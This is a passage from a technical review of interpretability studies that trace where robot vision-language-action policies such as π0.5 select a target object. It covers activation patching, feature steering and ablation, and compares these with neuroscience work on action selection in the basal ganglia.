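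The edits worked in four of the five policies, and the controls show that a disturbance of the right size is not enough. The controls are least convincing for SmolVLA, because they seem to be matched to the single shared direction, which also failed there, rather than to the edits that succeeded.

In π0.5, edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, while edits at layers 9 and 13 had no effect in a pilot, so the policy apparently processes the instruction early. But restoring the instruction's activity as early as layer 2 is not very different from typing the instruction back in. The result therefore shows that the goal travels through the VLM pathway, but not where the policy uses the goal to choose among the objects in front of it.

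No other instruction competed with the edit, either. The edits from another task could have filled this gap, because all ten goals were possible in the same scene in π0.5's test. If such an edit made the robot carry out the other task, that would be strong evidence. But the results count only completions of the original task. In π0.5 those fell from 12 to 2, which could mean that the robot did something else or that it did nothing.

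### From the name of an object to a place

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, from October 2026, gets much nearer to the step that matters. It separates three things a site could carry: the layout of the scene, V; the requested object, S; and the place where that object is, G. They are related by

G = V(S)

Selecting a target here means working out G. The study copies activity between matched runs to find out which of the three is transferred with it. The table extends the earlier example, in which the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right and the instruction is to pick up the apple. It shows where the arm should go after activity is copied from each kind of donor run.

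| Donor run | If the site carries the object | If it carries the layout | If it carries the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits swapped, "banana" | Right | Right | Left |
| Same scene, "banana" | Right | Left | Right |
| Fruits swapped, "apple" | Left | Right | Right |

No two columns match, so the three donors together can identify the content. The researchers used 13 pairs of household objects, eight noise seeds, and three policies (π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2). With these donors, they traced the requested object to its name, the place to later text tokens, and the layout to early image tokens. Even text with no words about location carried the place. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens, including a full stop, kept 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

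The study also located where the expert gets this information. MolmoBot has 36 connections between the two parts, and patching the one at layer 24 moved the predicted path more than halfway to the other object. The MolmoBot version that kept only three connections was built around the band around layer 24. The other policies had similar bands of one to three mid-to-late layers.

At these connections, a donor with a different object in the same place shifted the reach by at most 2.2% of the distance between the two reaches. This suggests that the expert receives a place, but it might instead receive both the name and the layout and compute the place from them. Copying both together would also leave the reach unchanged, because "banana" and the swapped layout would still indicate the left.

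The researchers therefore copied the image tokens, the name, or the text separately at the same depth. If the expert were combining two inputs, changing only one should have sent the arm to the wrong side. Changing only one moved the path by at most 5%, while donors with a different target location moved it by 42 to 88%. This is the best evidence so far that the VLM pathway has already selected the target by the time the expert reads from it.

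The evidence covers only the first plan of an episode, with two objects in two possible places, and nobody has repeated the test halfway through a reach. Because the results are averages, a shift of 35% could mean that the arm switched completely in about a third of cases, or that it always aimed about a third of the way across. Only a complete switch would be a change of selection, so the distribution of individual shifts would be more informative than the mean.

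It may not hold for every version of π0.5 either. When Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in the instruction but kept the LIBERO scene fixed, the hand's final position did not differ significantly between names on any of three suites. They conclude that the policy needs an object's name to start the task but does not use it to decide where to go. A version trained on LIBERO's repetitive layouts could well select its target differently from a version that has to find fruit on a real table.

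### The instruction inside the action expert

Even if the expert receives a finished choice, the instruction could still affect how the expert acts on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also from October 2026, altered instructions in 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks and traced the effect through the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". Naming objects that were not in the scene made little difference. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, which fits the finding that object names did not steer its reaches in LIBERO.

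To save computation, the study mostly used an approximation called attribution patching. It estimates what would happen from the slope of the loss:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_altered) · slope at a_altered

where a is the activity at a site under the original or the altered instruction. One backward pass gives the slope at every site at once. The researchers then checked some layers by actually patching them. In GR00T N1.7 the estimates and the real effects correlated at 0.946. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, or practically nothing.

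A straight-line estimate is likely to fail where a policy strongly favors one action. Suppose a policy's preference for the cup over the plate is tanh(5a), where a is the value at one site, −1 under the altered instruction and 1 under the original. Patching the site moves the preference from about −1 to about 1, a change of 2. But the curve's slope at a = −1 is only 0.0009, so the estimated change is 0.0018. The method would rank this site near the bottom even though patching it switches the action.

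π0.5's results with reversed directions look rather like this. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching gave effects of about −0.05 to −0.35. The paper suggests a threshold or saturation as the cause. For anyone searching for a selection site, this is an awkward way to fail, and a search based on attribution should include real patches at some of the sites it ranks low.

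The paper also suggests self-repair as a possible reason for negative values in late layers. But by its definition, a negative value means the altered instruction raised the loss, which needs no special explanation. The signs of the values are hard to interpret, so their sizes are more useful.

For π0.5, the instruction's effect was strongest in the expert's earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. In the other October study, the band that redirected the arm was later, at layers 14 to 16. These results don't necessarily conflict, because one measures how far the output departs from a demonstration and the other measures which way the hand goes. Early expert layers might take in information about the kind of movement, and later layers might take in information about the target, but neither study tested this.

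### Steering a choice and failing to remove it

Much smaller edits have changed which object a robot picks up. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) studies features that a sparse autoencoder found in π0.5. According to Grant and colleagues, these features could steer a physical robot's choice of object when its instruction was empty. This result has the same limitation as the goal-restoring edits, because no instruction competed with the feature.

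Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a linear controller. They fit a linear readout of some feature, such as the type of grasp or the identity of the object, to the activity averaged over all tokens in a layer. If the reading ξ falls below the desired minimum, the controller adds the smallest vector that corrects it:

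u = (ξ_min − ξ) · W / |W|²

where W holds the readout's weights. With W = (3, 4), a reading of 0.2 and a minimum of 0.7, the controller adds (0.06, 0.08), which raises the reading by exactly 0.5. In π0.5 this changed both the grasp and the chosen object.

The smallest change to the readout isn't necessarily a change to what the policy uses, so successful steering is evidence that the policy uses what the controller changed. It is weak evidence about location, however, because the controller adds the same vector at every token position in the layer. Buurmeijer and colleagues also point out that a later intervention can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out, so a controller that fails late in a reach may have been acting on the right site too late.

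*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushes activity towards patterns found in successful rollouts, which raised success rates by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. The paper infers that current VLAs have the relevant knowledge in the VLM pathway but fail to retrieve it when generating actions, which would place the fault in the transfer between the two. But successful rollouts differ from failed ones in grip and timing as well as in the choice of target, so the improvement could come from any of these.

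Removing features has been much less effective than adding them. Grant and colleagues found that 82% of single-feature ablations in X-VLA and 59% in GR00T N1.5 did not change task success. In π0.5's expert, the leading feature for a concept identified the long tasks that involved it with 100% accuracy. But on the suite with varied objects, ablating features chosen for their concepts left success at 93%, while ablating a feature chosen because it predicted the commands reduced success by 14 percentage points.

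The redundancy that Grant and colleagues suspect would explain this. Suppose three features each add 2 units to the preference for the plate, and the cup has 3 units in its favour. The plate wins by 6 to 3. If any one feature is ablated, the plate still wins by 4 to 3, so ablating each feature separately would suggest that none of them matters. If two are ablated, the cup wins by 3 to 2. In the silencing experiments on mouse premotor cortex, the plan similarly survived unless the light covered both hemispheres.

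The goal-restoring edits offer some support for this. A direction built from 32 features of π0.5's VLM pathway restored the task in 64 of 150 rollouts, nearly as many as the 74 for the full direction at that layer. A modest group of features can therefore restore the goal, even if no single one is essential. Ablating such groups together would be a more direct test.

A null result can also occur because the ablated feature was inactive. The ablation subtracts only what a feature is contributing at that moment, and the autoencoder keeps just 64 features active for each token, so ablating any other feature changes nothing. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring features that are often active, but a count of how often each ablation altered the stream would show whether inactivity explains a given null result.

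### Selection in the brain

Neuroscientists have not traced action selection to a single brain area. Silencing parietal area LIP temporarily biased monkeys' choices, silencing the superior colliculus changed how much evidence the monkeys needed before committing to a choice, and premotor cortex holds the plan once they have chosen. The classic candidate is the basal ganglia. In the standard account, a pause in the firing of their output neurons releases the selected movement.

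*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) tested this account in mice that reached through a slot for a drop of water. Recordings from the substantia nigra pars reticulata, the main output nucleus, showed that its overall activity rose during the reach. Silencing it with light for four seconds made the mice reach less often, whereas the standard account predicts that movement should become easier.

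Silencing the nucleus with a light pulse of 12.5 milliseconds, a small fraction of a reach, stopped a reach that was already under way, and the mouse then started again. The effect was strong while the paw was moving outwards and weaker once it was grasping or returning. Exciting the nucleus for the same time made the paw move faster and bent its path, but the steps of the reach still followed their usual order.

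The excitation result is good evidence that this output helps shape a movement in progress. The evidence that it selects actions is weaker. Ruan and Yin refer to action selection because silencing changed how often the mice reached, but with one spout and one way of getting water, the mice chose only whether to reach. An aborted reach also resembles SmolVLA's stall, and it could result from losing the choice, the drive or the signal that keeps the movement going.

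A further reason for caution is that a slower method of silencing, a drug that acted on the nucleus more broadly, made the movements slower and shorter but left the success rate unchanged. Sudden and gradual loss differed similarly in rats and songbirds, where gradual loss gave downstream circuits time to adjust. The drug may instead have silenced the neurons less, since weak light had similar effects.

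Timing alone doesn't identify action selection in policies either. In GR00T N1.5, ablating features only during the early part of an episode lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as ablating them throughout (30.5). Ablating them in the middle or at the end lowered it by about 14 points. An early choice would produce this pattern, but so would an error in any early step that the rest of the task depends on.

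In the basal ganglia, a nucleus that helps to start a reach can also control its speed. A policy's expert may likewise have more than one function, so evidence that it executes movements doesn't rule out that it also selects them.

### Candidate sites and what would distinguish them

The next table shows what to expect from a site that selects an action, one that relays a choice already made, and one that executes it. It assumes that the scene contains a cup and a plate, and that later stages follow whatever input they receive.

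| Test | Selects | Relays | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small push, both targets equally good | Complete reaches, sometimes for the other target | End point shifts slightly | Path or grip suffers |
| Same push, one target clearly better | Little effect | Same slight shift | Same damage |
| Activity copied from a run with the other target | Complete reach for the other target | Complete reach for the other target | Recorded movement, even if the object has moved |
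| Activity replaced by its average | Skilled reaches, no preference for the named target | The same, or a stall | Clumsy movement or none |
| Finished choice present at an earlier site | No | Yes | Yes |

The most common interventions, copying and averaging, don't show whether a site selects an action or only relays it. Most of the published evidence for π0.5 comes from these interventions. The table below lists the evidence by site, with "empty" where none of the studies discussed here has a result.

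| Site in π0.5 | Activity copied from another run | Intervention over whole rollouts | Removal | Small push, equal targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tokens, early VLM layers | First plan aims at the copied object, wherever it now is | Edit restores the task in up to 137 of 150 | Filler instruction: 12 of 150 succeed | Empty |
| Image tokens, early VLM layers | First plan follows the copied layout | Empty | Empty | Empty |
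| Text and image tokens, later VLM layers | First plan aims at the copied place | Pilot edits at layers 9 and 13 failed | Empty without retraining | Empty |
| Connections at layers 14 to 16 | First plan moves over 70% of the way to the copied place | Expert limited to these layers: 67 of 100, against 64 | Empty | Empty |
| Earlier expert layers | Changes the loss; reaches not tested | Empty | Single features: often no effect, sometimes total failure | Empty |
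| Last two expert layers | Playback | Override rate of 99.6% | Uninformative, as it erases the commands | Empty |

Together, the rows indicate that the policy selects a named object in the middle of the VLM pathway. The name and the layout are still separate in the early layers, and the object's location is available in the later ones. The connections then relay the selection, and the last expert layers execute it. This supports a narrower version of Grant and colleagues' claim, though most of the evidence does not come from their injections.

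The claim could still fail in the last column, which is empty. If the instruction is "pick up a cup" and there are two identical cups, the VLM pathway may pass both locations to the expert, whose starting noise may then decide between them. In that case, the VLM pathway would select cups over plates, and the expert would select which cup. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets strengthens features tied to particular training episodes, so this division of selection could also shift as a policy learns a new set of tasks.

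One gap might be easy to fill. Grant and colleagues have released data for more than 394,000 episodes. If these include the edits taken from another task, someone could score which of the ten tasks the robot actually did in those episodes.
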